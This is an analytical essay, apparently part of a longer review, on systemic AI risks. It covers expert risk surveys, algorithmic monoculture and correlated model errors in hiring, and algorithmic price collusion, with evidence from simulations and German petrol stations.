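More than 100 experts contributed to the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report similarly divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks cover only two topics, labour markets and human autonomy.

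The list is short partly because Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. In his foreword, Bengio explains that rigorous analysis is especially valuable when uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report complements other work, including that of a United Nations scientific panel.

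A policymaker who wants a current review of AI's environmental effects therefore has to look elsewhere. But the omissions do not mean that the writers found the missing risks unlikely, minor or solved, or that they consider jobs and autonomy the two most serious systemic risks. Deciding where the frontier ends also takes judgment. In another foreword, an Indian minister includes concentration of power among the challenges that the edition reviews, but the edition has no separate section on it.

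The EU's code of practice for model developers uses the term "systemic risks" for quite different risks. According to Hacker and colleagues, the code specifies four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Bengio and colleagues cover all four under malicious use or malfunctions.

### How likely do experts think these risks are?

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to estimate the probabilities of risks in the Repository's 24 subdomains. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

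Each expert rated only risks within their own expertise, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts did this for two scenarios, one in which governments and organisations carry on as they are and one in which they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

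If nothing changes, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Some of the highest estimates were:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive races | 16.6% | 7% |

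Environmental harm (12 percent) and inequality and unemployment (11 percent) also stayed above 10 percent even with practical efforts. Saeri and colleagues attribute much of this persistence to market structure and to feedback between commercial and political power, which technical safeguards inside a model can't fix.

When all the experts picked their three biggest concerns from the full list, no more than 26.8 percent chose any one risk. Concentration of power came second with 23.5 percent, and 21.6 percent chose the loss of a shared reality. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but only twentieth by severity.

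I would not take the probabilities at face value. Experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. In earlier forecasting tournaments, estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent, although those tournaments set a much higher threshold for catastrophe, around 800 million deaths.

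The financial threshold causes a particular problem for systemic risks. A loss of $100 billion is about 0.1% of the world's annual output, and AI could cost workers that much in wages over five years without any labour market breaking down. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. They also suspect that experts can picture a catastrophic attack more easily than a catastrophic but gradual social change, which could distort the comparison between the two.

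The estimates also can't simply be combined, because the categories overlap and one disaster could count under several of them. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent. If the catastrophes all tended to happen together, the chance of at least one could be as low as 21.5 percent, the highest single estimate. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability.

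Another survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), used the AI Act's definition of systemic risk and asked experts which measures would reduce such risks, not how likely the risks were. According to the notice for Uuk's talk, 76 experts rated 27 measures, and three stood out as both effective and feasible: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, having outsiders audit models before release, and assessing risks before release.

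### Which risks appear on several lists?

The table compares four lists that use "systemic" as a label. One of them, *The AI Risk Spectrum*, separates systemic risks from misuse and misalignment (AI that pursues the wrong goals).

| Risk | Uuk and colleagues | Maham and Küspert | *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and inequality | Systemic | Systemic | Systemic | Systemic |
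| Concentration of power | Systemic | Systemic | Systemic | No separate section |
| Shared knowledge and public debate | Systemic | Partly systemic, partly unreliability | Systemic | Mainly malicious use |
| Human autonomy and skills | Only among the sources | Not listed | Systemic | Systemic |
| Environment | Systemic | Not listed | Not listed | Outside the 2026 scope |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Systemic | Misuse | Misuse | Malicious use |
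| Loss of control | Systemic | Unreliability | Misalignment | Malfunction |

Harm to jobs is the only risk classed as systemic on all four lists, though concentration of power and damage to public debate come close. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people worked on several of the lists. Slattery co-wrote Uuk's review, and Uuk co-wrote the paper on the Repository. Carina Prunkl, who also co-wrote the review, was a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report. Uuk and colleagues also used Maham and Küspert's brief to choose search terms for the review.

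Most of the recurring risks fit only the broad sense of systemic risk. Mass unemployment would be a huge social problem, but it doesn't require one failure to set off another. The same is true of a few companies gaining too much power, people losing skills, or data centres using more electricity. Public debate is a less clear case, because people who can't tell real evidence from fakes may stop trusting either, and that distrust could spread much as it does among bank depositors.

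The mechanisms that fit the narrow sense of systemic risk appear mostly among Uuk and colleagues' 50 sources of risk rather than their 13 risk categories. They include reliance on the same few models, platforms that become single points of failure, networks that spread problems, and systems too fast for people to correct in time. Darius and colleagues built their whole taxonomy around such mechanisms, sorting risks by how AI systems interact, for example by communicating, forming coalitions or drawing on shared resources. The taxonomy is not specific to one sector, and they note that some of the risks may not occur in every sector.

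## What happens when many decisions depend on the same few models?

Suppose three employers each use a screening tool that wrongly rejects 10 percent of qualified applicants, and 1,000 qualified people apply to all three. If the tools err independently, the chance that all three reject a given person is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent, so about one of the 1,000 is rejected by every employer. If the employers share one tool, all three reject the same 100 people.

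Both cases involve 300 wrong rejections. Independent tools would wrongly reject 243 people once, 27 people twice and one person three times. The shared tool would wrongly reject 100 people three times each and nobody else. Each tool would have a measured error rate of 10 percent in both cases, so no one could distinguish them by testing a single tool before release.

Researchers call reliance on the same few models algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. The term also covers decision-makers who use different models that make similar errors. Researchers fear it could lead to outcome homogenisation, in which the same people get the same bad result from many supposedly separate decision-makers. There are related worries about banks that share a supplier and people who write with the same chatbot, but much of the theory concerns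 hiring.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure homogenisation. They divide the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share one would expect if the failures were independent:

H = (observed rate of universal failure) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Here f₁ to fₖ are the failure rates of the k decision-makers. H is 0.001/0.001 = 1 with independent tools and 0.1/0.001 = 100 with the shared tool.

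The ratio deliberately excludes accuracy, so a high value doesn't mean that many people suffer. If the shared tool wrongly rejected only 1 percent of qualified applicants, H would rise to 10,000, even though ten people would be shut out instead of 100. Calculating H for individuals requires knowing how several employers treated the same person, which researchers often can't find out, partly for privacy reasons.

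### How few suppliers are there?

A few vendors have sold screening tools to many employers. Bommasani and colleagues cite 2021 figures from HireVue, which had 700 client companies, including more than 30 percent of the Fortune 100 (the largest US companies by revenue). They also cite a 2021 count of five to ten prominent vendors of the algorithms that colleges use to manage enrolment. These figures are five years old and don't show how many decisions the tools influenced. A vendor may tailor its tool to each client, and an employer may weigh the tool's score against other information, so two clients of one vendor won't always reject the same people.

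*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) puts the number of major general-purpose language models at roughly three to five. Far more are available, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) mentions a public leaderboard with over 2,000. But models from different makers can still make the same mistakes. When a Google model and one from the company Writer both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87 percent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

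Counting suppliers can be a misleading way to judge how similar decisions are. Clients of the same supplier may decide differently if they adapt its tool, while rival suppliers' tools may make the same errors.

### Why each employer gains from the shared tool

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that employers can rationally adopt a shared tool and all end up with worse staff. In the paper's main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A candidate's true value is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluators or use an algorithm's ranking. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives every firm that uses it the same ranking, whereas each firm's evaluators make their own mistakes. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate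 still available.

The table uses invented scores for the average quality of a firm's hire.

| | Rival uses its own evaluators | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluators | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 5.8 | 5.3 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whether its rival relies on people (5.8 against 5.5) or also uses the algorithm (5.3 against 5.2). So both firms buy it and get 5.3 each, when they could have had 5.5 each by relying on their own people. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to the shortcut in Braess's road network.

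Two conditions produce the result. First, if two rankings are equally accurate, the firm that hires second does better with an independent ranking than with the next name on its rival's list. Second, a firm whose rival ranks candidates less accurately has better candidates left to choose from, because the rival is less likely to have hired the best one.

Let U_A and U_H be the average value of the first firm's hire when it uses the algorithm or its own evaluators. For the second firm, let U_AH be the average value when the first firm used the algorithm and the second used its own evaluators, and define U_AA and U_HH in the same way. Since each firm is equally likely to go first, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm should use it too if

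U_A + U_AA > U_H + U_AH.

When the shared algorithm is only as accurate as the firms' own evaluators, U_A + U_AA is less than U_H + U_AH, because a second opinion helps. As the algorithm improves, U_A + U_AA rises until the two sums are equal. At that point, the total value of both hires with the shared algorithm, U_A + U_AA, equals U_H + U_AH. If both firms had used their own evaluators, the total would have been U_H + U_HH, which is higher because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, both firms strictly prefer it, but together they hire worse people than they would have with their own evaluators.

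No firm makes a mistake here, and nothing unusual has to happen in the economy. But the model assumes that candidates accept whatever offer they get and that firms know how accurate each ranking is. It also measures welfare only by the quality of the people hired, so it leaves out applicants' interests.

The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated are mostly small. In one case with three candidates, the shared algorithm lowered total value by about 4 percent. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm got a value of about 0.551 instead of 0.552. A sufficiently accurate algorithm removes the loss. In one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm has no effect. In another, with 15 candidates, the second firm can do better with its rival's list than with an equally accurate one of its own.

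They left open how large the loss could get. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) bounds it in a more general model with any number of firms and sources of advice. (Robert Kleinberg wrote this paper with Sinanaj and Tardos; Jon Kleinberg built the 2021 model.) When no firm can gain by changing its source alone, the total value of the hires is at least half of the best total that any combination of sources could achieve.

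The proof compares the firms' actual hires with those they would make under the best combination of sources. If rivals have already hired people who account for at least half of the best total, the actual total must also be at least half, because it includes them. Otherwise, more than half of the best total is still available when each firm's turn comes. Each firm could then switch to its source in the best combination and expect to get at least its share of what is available. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms together must already be getting at least half of the best total.

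Robert Kleinberg and colleagues call this reassuring, but it guarantees only that the loss is no more than 50 percent. The result also assumes that no hire has negative value and that each source is at least as likely to rank any two candidates correctly as to reverse them. If a source is biased enough to violate the second assumption, the guarantee weakens, and in extreme cases there is no limit on the loss. Different sources must also err independently, which is doubtful for language models.

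### The moral case against being shut out everywhere

Applicants have a different complaint. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) traces the most prominent objection to shared tools to the philosopher Kathleen Creel and her co-authors, including the legal scholar Deborah Hellman. Creel and Hellman first concede that an employer has no general duty to choose its staff sensibly. A tool might mark down graduates of one college because the few in its training data happened to be bad employees. They think that is a silly reason to reject someone, but the applicant can try elsewhere.

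If most employers use the same hiring tool, an applicant it rejects has few other places to apply. Creel and Hellman argue that shutting someone out of a whole area of life as important as work or credit needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. Even a rule that serves employers well may not justify a severe exclusion. The argument doesn't depend on the applicant's race or sex, so a tool could pass every standard fairness test and still cause this harm.

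Hedden and Raghavan recount the real case of Kyle Behm, which the writer Cathy O'Neil has described. Behm applied for one job after another and was turned down each time. He eventually learned that the firms were all using the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently picked up on his mental health condition.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared tool does not by itself put more people out of work. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will end up without one however the firms rank them. An applicant rejected by one firm also won't necessarily be rejected by the others, because the person ranked second at one firm may rank first at the next once the winner has taken a job. They also doubt that it matters much whether a human ever looked at an application if the applicant doesn't get the job.

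This reply works best when the number of places is fixed. A bank can lend less if fewer applicants pass its threshold, so a shared error could reduce the total number of loans. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a fixed threshold would make independent tools less exclusionary, but say that this amounts to assuming more jobs. That objection is fair in hiring, but in lending, independent tools may actually produce more loans. Even with a fixed number of jobs, a shared tool could leave the same ten people out of work year after year, while independent tools would be more likely to leave out different people each year.

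### Some applicants do better with a shared tool

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market with many firms and many applicants, who have their own preferences about where to work. Every firm wants the best people but sees only a noisy estimate of each person's value. Firms that share a tool all use the same estimate for a given applicant, while independent tools give each firm a separate estimate.

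Firms hire the same number of people whether they use independent tools or a shared one, but they hire different people. With independent tools, an applicant needs only one estimate above the hiring bar, so their best result across all the firms determines whether they get a job. When there are many firms and extreme errors are rare enough, this best result is a good guide to ability, and the firms hire almost only the strongest applicants, even though they share no information. With a shared tool, one estimate that is too low can keep a strong applicant out of every firm.

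But someone who scores well on a shared tool gets offers from every firm and can choose among them. In Peng and Garg's theoretical model, everyone hired under a shared tool gets their first choice. Applicants are therefore better off on average, measured by how much they like the job they get. A shared tool gives a strong applicant a better chance of their favourite job but a higher risk of getting no job.

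A shared tool also reduces the advantage of sending out many applications, since each extra application no longer brings a new estimate of the applicant. This matters for equality because, as Peng and Garg note, US college applicants who sent 15 or more applications through one common system were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. But the model assumes that all firms value the same qualities, and it doesn't cover a shared tool that is biased against a group.

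### Discrimination at scale

Human hiring is also biased, but some firms discriminate more than others. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which 21 percent of firms accounted for 46 percent of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant who faces discrimination at one of those firms has a better chance at the others. If every firm used the same hiring tool, its bias would apply everywhere. The tool might be more or less biased than the average firm is now, but applicants could no longer avoid its bias by going to a fairer employer.

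Hedden and Raghavan doubt that sharing one hiring tool generally makes a whole group more likely to be shut out. If every available tool has an extreme bias against one group or another, a shared tool is sure to exclude some group completely, while a mixture of tools may not. If no tool has such a bias, a shared tool can't exclude a whole group, but a mixture could by chance. They also see an advantage in sharing, because investigators can trace hiring outcomes to a single ranking and correct it. With many tools, the outcome depends on how all the rankings interact and on which firm hires first.

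Bias in a shared tool is easier to find, but it does more harm if nobody looks for it. Comparing racial groups may not be enough to find it. In census data, Bommasani and colleagues found little homogenisation across racial groups, with H close to 1, but noticeably more across individuals. A check that compares only group averages would miss people whom every model fails for reasons unrelated to their group.

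### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether models that share components fail the same people. In one experiment, they trained separate models to predict outcomes such as employment, income and health insurance. Some sets of models were trained on the same examples, while others used different examples from the same source. Models trained on the same examples were generally more likely to fail the same people, although overall error rates were nearly identical.

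Their tests of shared models gave mixed results. They adapted a general image model to detect earrings and necklaces in photos of celebrities, and compared it with models trained from scratch. The latter were the most homogeneous, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. With text, homogeneity depended on how they adapted the shared model. The experiments used models that are small by today's standards and didn't examine real hiring or lending decisions.

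Kim and colleagues ran a much larger test on language models, using the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. They compared the models in pairs and looked only at questions that both models got wrong, to avoid counting shared knowledge as a shared flaw.

| | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
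|---|---|---|
| 71 models, mostly with four answer options | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models, mostly with ten answer options | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even across companies. If that pattern continues, models bought from competing vendors will be less independent of each other as they improve.

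Shared errors can also distort testing, because developers often use one language model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as graders overrated weaker models, since a grader marks a wrong answer as correct if the grader would have given the same answer.

Researchers had 20 language models rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions and simulated a job market. If each of 20 firms interviewed a random quarter of applicants, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent, would get no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model to pick its top quarter, about 20 percent got no interview. If all the firms shared one model and the same job description, 75 percent would get none, because every firm would interview the same quarter. Some of the 20 percent were presumably a bad fit for the job, so not all of those rejections were mistakes.

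When Kim and colleagues simulated firms that could each hire only one person, the results largely matched Peng and Garg's predictions. Applicants got jobs they liked better when firms shared a model. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chances under a shared model, but raised them sevenfold when firms chose at random. Among the language-model options, employers did worst when they all shared one randomly chosen model and best when each used one of the latest models. The latest models made more similar errors than a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy more than made up for this.

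### The baseline problem

Random guessing may be the wrong comparison, since some questions are hard for everyone and some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose the three employers from the opening example now use tools that have nothing in common. One qualified applicant in five has an unusual career history. Each tool independently rejects half of these applicants and accepts everyone with an ordinary history, so its error rate is still 10 percent. The chance that all three tools reject the same unusual applicant is 0.5³, or 12.5 percent, which shuts out 25 of the 1,000 applicants. H is then 0.025/0.001 = 25, which looks like strong monoculture. But a researcher who took career history into account would expect 25 people to be shut out, so H would fall to 1.

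In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) showed that this problem affects real data. They reanalysed the same two leaderboards with a method from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty. Once they allowed questions to differ in difficulty, much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. The criticism comes from within the field, since Garg co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues and Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 hiring model.

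Researchers can also underestimate how correlated models are. They have to infer a question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it will look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess correlation, although those models probably share much of their design and training. The correlation appeared once they added models from other companies, because some of these could answer questions that OpenAI's could not. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

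They could not determine whether the roughly 71 models on the smaller leaderboard form a monoculture. They concluded that some monoculture remains on the larger, more varied leaderboard. The models fell into two clusters, which corresponded more closely to who had built the models than to which kinds of question they answered well. They advise researchers to justify their choice of baseline in advance and to check whether the result holds under other reasonable baselines.

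The choice of baseline affects which remedy would work, though the 25 applicants in the example get no interview either way. If an unusual career history makes anyone's ability hard to judge, switching vendors won't help much, and employers need better information, perhaps from a work test. If every vendor trained its tool on data with few such people, the difficulty is itself a flaw the tools share, and better data could fix it.

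### Do models' shared errors reach human forecasters?

If people consult similar models before making up their own minds, their judgments could also become less independent of one another. Spiro compared the errors of three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. All three are now older models. Each gave a probability for every question, and Spiro calculated the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

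Spiro compares this correlation of 0.77 with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical among human forecasters, and concludes that the three models are nearly a single source. That may go too far. Two forecasters who answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because the outcomes are the same for both. Some of the 0.77 may therefore reflect events that were hard to predict rather than a flaw the models share.

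To see whether such errors had spread to people, Spiro looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards the truth, as expected when news comes in. After accounting for this, Spiro found no significant influence from the models.

This is weak evidence that people are immune. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Spiro calculates that a proper test would need about 500 such questions. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled. Their average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models, so they had little reason to copy a chatbot. People who know less about a subject may rely more on chatbots.

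Spiro also compared the topics on which people and models tended to make errors. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns were already similar, with a correlation of 0.87, and Spiro suggests that the models had picked up human biases from their training data. Afterwards, the correlation was −0.28. With only five topics, neither correlation is statistically significant.

### Can developers remove the shared errors?

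Creel and Hellman propose adding randomness. Developers can often build several models that are about equally accurate but reject different people. Suppose ten tools each wrongly reject a different 100 of the 1,000 qualified applicants. If the three employers all use the same tool, all three reject the same 100 people. If each employer instead picks one of the ten at random for every application, each qualified applicant has a 10 percent chance of rejection at each employer but only a 0.1 percent chance of rejection at all three. The employers lose no accuracy. Hedden and Raghavan discuss another option, which is to combine the models into a single ranking. This could improve accuracy, but anyone who ranked low would do so at every employer.

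Randomness can't help a person whom all ten tools reject. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines when a developer with a single dataset can avoid this by training several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. Whether this works depends on where the errors come from. When an error comes from random choices made during training, the same data can produce a correct answer on one run and a wrong one on another, so training again with new random choices can help. Under certain conditions, the chance that every model fails a given person shrinks exponentially with the number of runs.

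Other errors come from the data. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a group of qualified people who look unqualified on paper, and the developer has 1,000 randomly chosen records. The chance that none of the records comes from this group is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If none does, every model may reject the whole group, however many times the developer retrains, because nothing in the data shows that these people are qualified. With 5,000 records, the chance falls to about 0.7 percent. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid the need for more data.

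Extra records help only if they come from the whole population. If they all come from employers that never hired anyone from the group, even a million records may not include one example of a member succeeding at work.

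## Can AI systems that each work as intended do harm together?

Companies' AI systems can also harm people together even when they come from different suppliers and work without error. Suppose two petrol stations on the same road each use a program to set the prices that maximise profit. Each program tracks the other station's prices and adjusts its own in response, and eventually both stations charge more than they did when their owners set the prices. The owners have never spoken to each other, and both programs have worked as intended.

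Economists call it algorithmic collusion when learning programs reach prices above the competitive level although nobody designed them to. If the programs' owners had agreed on those prices, they would have formed a cartel, which is illegal in most countries. Competition law mostly targets such agreements and rarely covers tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high just by watching and reacting to each other. Regulators have tolerated tacit collusion partly because people find it hard to sustain, especially with more than two sellers.

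### Why a seller might not undercut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs find it easier. In their simulated market, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make. Most customers prefer the cheaper product, but some stay with the dearer one and others buy nothing. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the share of potential customers who buy from firm 1 is

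q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1).

The table shows the profits that follow from this formula for every 100 potential customers.

| | Prices of firms 1 and 2 | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | 1.47 and 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.92 and 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| Firm 1 undercuts | 1.66 and 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

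Neither firm can gain by changing its price alone at the competitive price, but at the monopoly price either can earn an extra 7 by undercutting the other. If they set prices only once, both have a reason to undercut. But if firm 2 responds by charging 1.47 in the next round, the best firm 1 can do is charge 1.47 too. It then earns 22 instead of 34, a loss of 12 that outweighs the 7 it gained. As long as firm 1 values profit in the next round at least two-thirds as much as profit in this one, the threat of one round of low prices is enough to stop it from undercutting.

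### How the programs learn

Calvano and colleagues used a simple method called Q-learning. Each program can choose among 15 prices and remembers only what both firms charged in the last round. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, so the program keeps a table with 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells. Each cell, Q(s, a), holds an estimate of the profit the firm will make from now on if it charges price a in situation s, with later profits counting for less. After each round, the program updates one cell:

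new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit this round + δ × highest Q in the next situation)

α is the weight on new information and δ is the weight on the future. Suppose a cell holds 5.0, the firm earns 0.3 this round, and the best cell in the next situation holds 5.6. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the new value is 0.85 × 5.0 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 5.6), or about 5.09, so the program's estimate for that price in that situation rises slightly.

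The programs start with no knowledge of the market and can't send each other messages. At first they choose prices at random, but over time they increasingly choose the price with the highest estimate. The chance of a random price in round t is e^(−βt), which in the main experiment was still about 14 percent after 500,000 rounds.

To measure collusion, Calvano and colleagues calculated how far profits had risen from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

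Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

They ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, and the average Δ was between 70 and 90 percent. In the main experiment it was 85 percent, which is about 32 per 100 customers in the table above. The average fell to 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four, a slower decline than in most experiments with people.

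High prices alone don't prove collusion, since badly designed programs might fail to find a better price. Calvano and colleagues therefore also ran programs that gave much less weight to future profits, so the threat of later low prices should have less effect. With δ = 0.35, Δ dropped to 16 percent, and the limited choice of prices could account for up to 12 of those points.

### Do the programs punish price cuts?

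Once prices had settled, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The other program cut its price too, and both then returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven rounds. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other program cut its price by about 13 percent, to 1.54. The forced cut reduced the first program's long-run profits in more than 95 percent of cases, typically by 3 to 4 percent. After a small forced cut, both prices fell further before recovering, which would be odd if they were just drifting back to their old levels.

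Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) dispute this in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They repeated the experiment and got the same high prices and the same reaction to a forced price cut. But when they switched off learning and tested the finished strategies directly, they found that the punishment deterred only "the deviation no optimizer would choose". Other price cuts would have been profitable, but the programs never tried them.

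*Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows mathematically how prices could get stuck in this way. It gives conditions under which firms that use Q-learning keep charging high prices once they stop experimenting, and a minimum probability that this happens. The result holds for any number of firms and any finite list of prices.

Customers pay too much under either explanation, but the explanation matters for regulation. If threats of retaliation keep prices high, a regulator could test a company's program by showing it a rival's price cut and checking whether it retaliates. The test is much less informative if programs retaliate against the cut they are shown but other cuts would still be profitable. High prices that last only because nobody tries a lower one should also be more fragile, because a human manager or a better program could undercut them and profit.

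### How realistic are the simulations?

In a typical setting, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) cites a real market where prices change about once an hour. At that pace, 850,000 rounds would take 97 years. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the programs settle, and that a company could train its program in a simulation before using it.

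Training in advance is of limited help because each pair of programs learns its own way of coordinating. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, Δ fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original 850,000 rounds, but at one round per hour, a tenth of that is still almost ten years.

*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022; published in *Management Science* in 2026) criticizes the simulations more broadly. It argues that Q-learning finds collusive strategies only on timescales that don't matter to a firm, and only if competitors commit to the same algorithm. A real company can replace its software whenever a competitor takes its customers. Calvano and colleagues did find weaker collusion in a less stable market, where a third firm entered and left at random. Δ fell below 60 percent,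 and undercutting was profitable in a sizeable share of cases.

A more basic problem is that few companies may be using Q-learning to set prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of the field, finds little evidence that companies do. It also describes experiments in which collusion broke down once the programs ran outside the environment they were trained in.

Automated pricing is common. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon, which found that over a third of sellers already used it in 2015. The simulations show that collusion without communication is possible, but they can't show how often it happens in real markets, where companies rarely reveal what software they use.

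### Petrol stations in Germany

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time, so researchers can see what each station charged and when. Pricing software that uses AI became widely available there in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to compare profit margins before and after stations adopted the software.

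No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how each station set prices. They tracked four measures, including how often a station changed its price each day and how fast it reacted to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed sharply within four weeks. About 20 percent of stations met this test, most of them around the middle of 2017.

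Stations that adopt new software may differ from the others in ways that also affect margins, such as having better managers. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the share of stations of the same brand that had adopted. A brand's headquarters may pay for software or training across its network, which makes a station more likely to adopt regardless of how good its manager is. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), report that adoption raised margins by roughly 15 percent on average.

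Assad and colleagues compared markets of different sizes to test whether margins were higher simply because the software predicts demand better. If so, margins should also have risen at stations with no local competitors and in two-station markets where only one station had adopted the software. Margins did not rise in either case, but they did rise in two-station markets where both had adopted. In markets of two or three stations, margins were almost 40 percent higher where every station had adopted than where none had.

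In their 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues estimated the increase in two-station markets at 3.2 cents per litre, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank. They identified adopters by three signs instead of four, and found a smaller average effect (9 percent) but a similar effect where both stations had adopted (38 percent). The method of identifying adopters therefore seems to affect the average more than it affects the result for fully automated markets.

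Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. From then on, a station was more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Both findings fit the idea that the programs learned that undercutting is unprofitable. A year is much less time than Q-learning needed in the simulations, so the real software probably learns differently.

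The study can't show whether the stations used different programs or the same one. The economist Joseph Harrington notes that software from one outside supplier, a2i Systems, was widely used in Germany (Harrington, 2024). If both stations in a town bought their software from the same company, the software's design might explain the higher margins better than two programs learning separately would. Partly for this reason, Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to survey the software that stations use. They also say they know of no direct evidence that any petrol brand or software company broke the law.

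American courts are hearing cases about shared pricing software. Fisher (2025) lists lawsuits over rents, hotel rooms and payments by health insurers, including one against the rental software company RealPage. The plaintiffs allege that competitors gave private data to one software company and accepted the prices it recommended. If so, the companies coordinated through a middleman, which existing law can treat as a conspiracy. Programs that learn separately and see only public prices pose a different problem.

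### Language models as price setters

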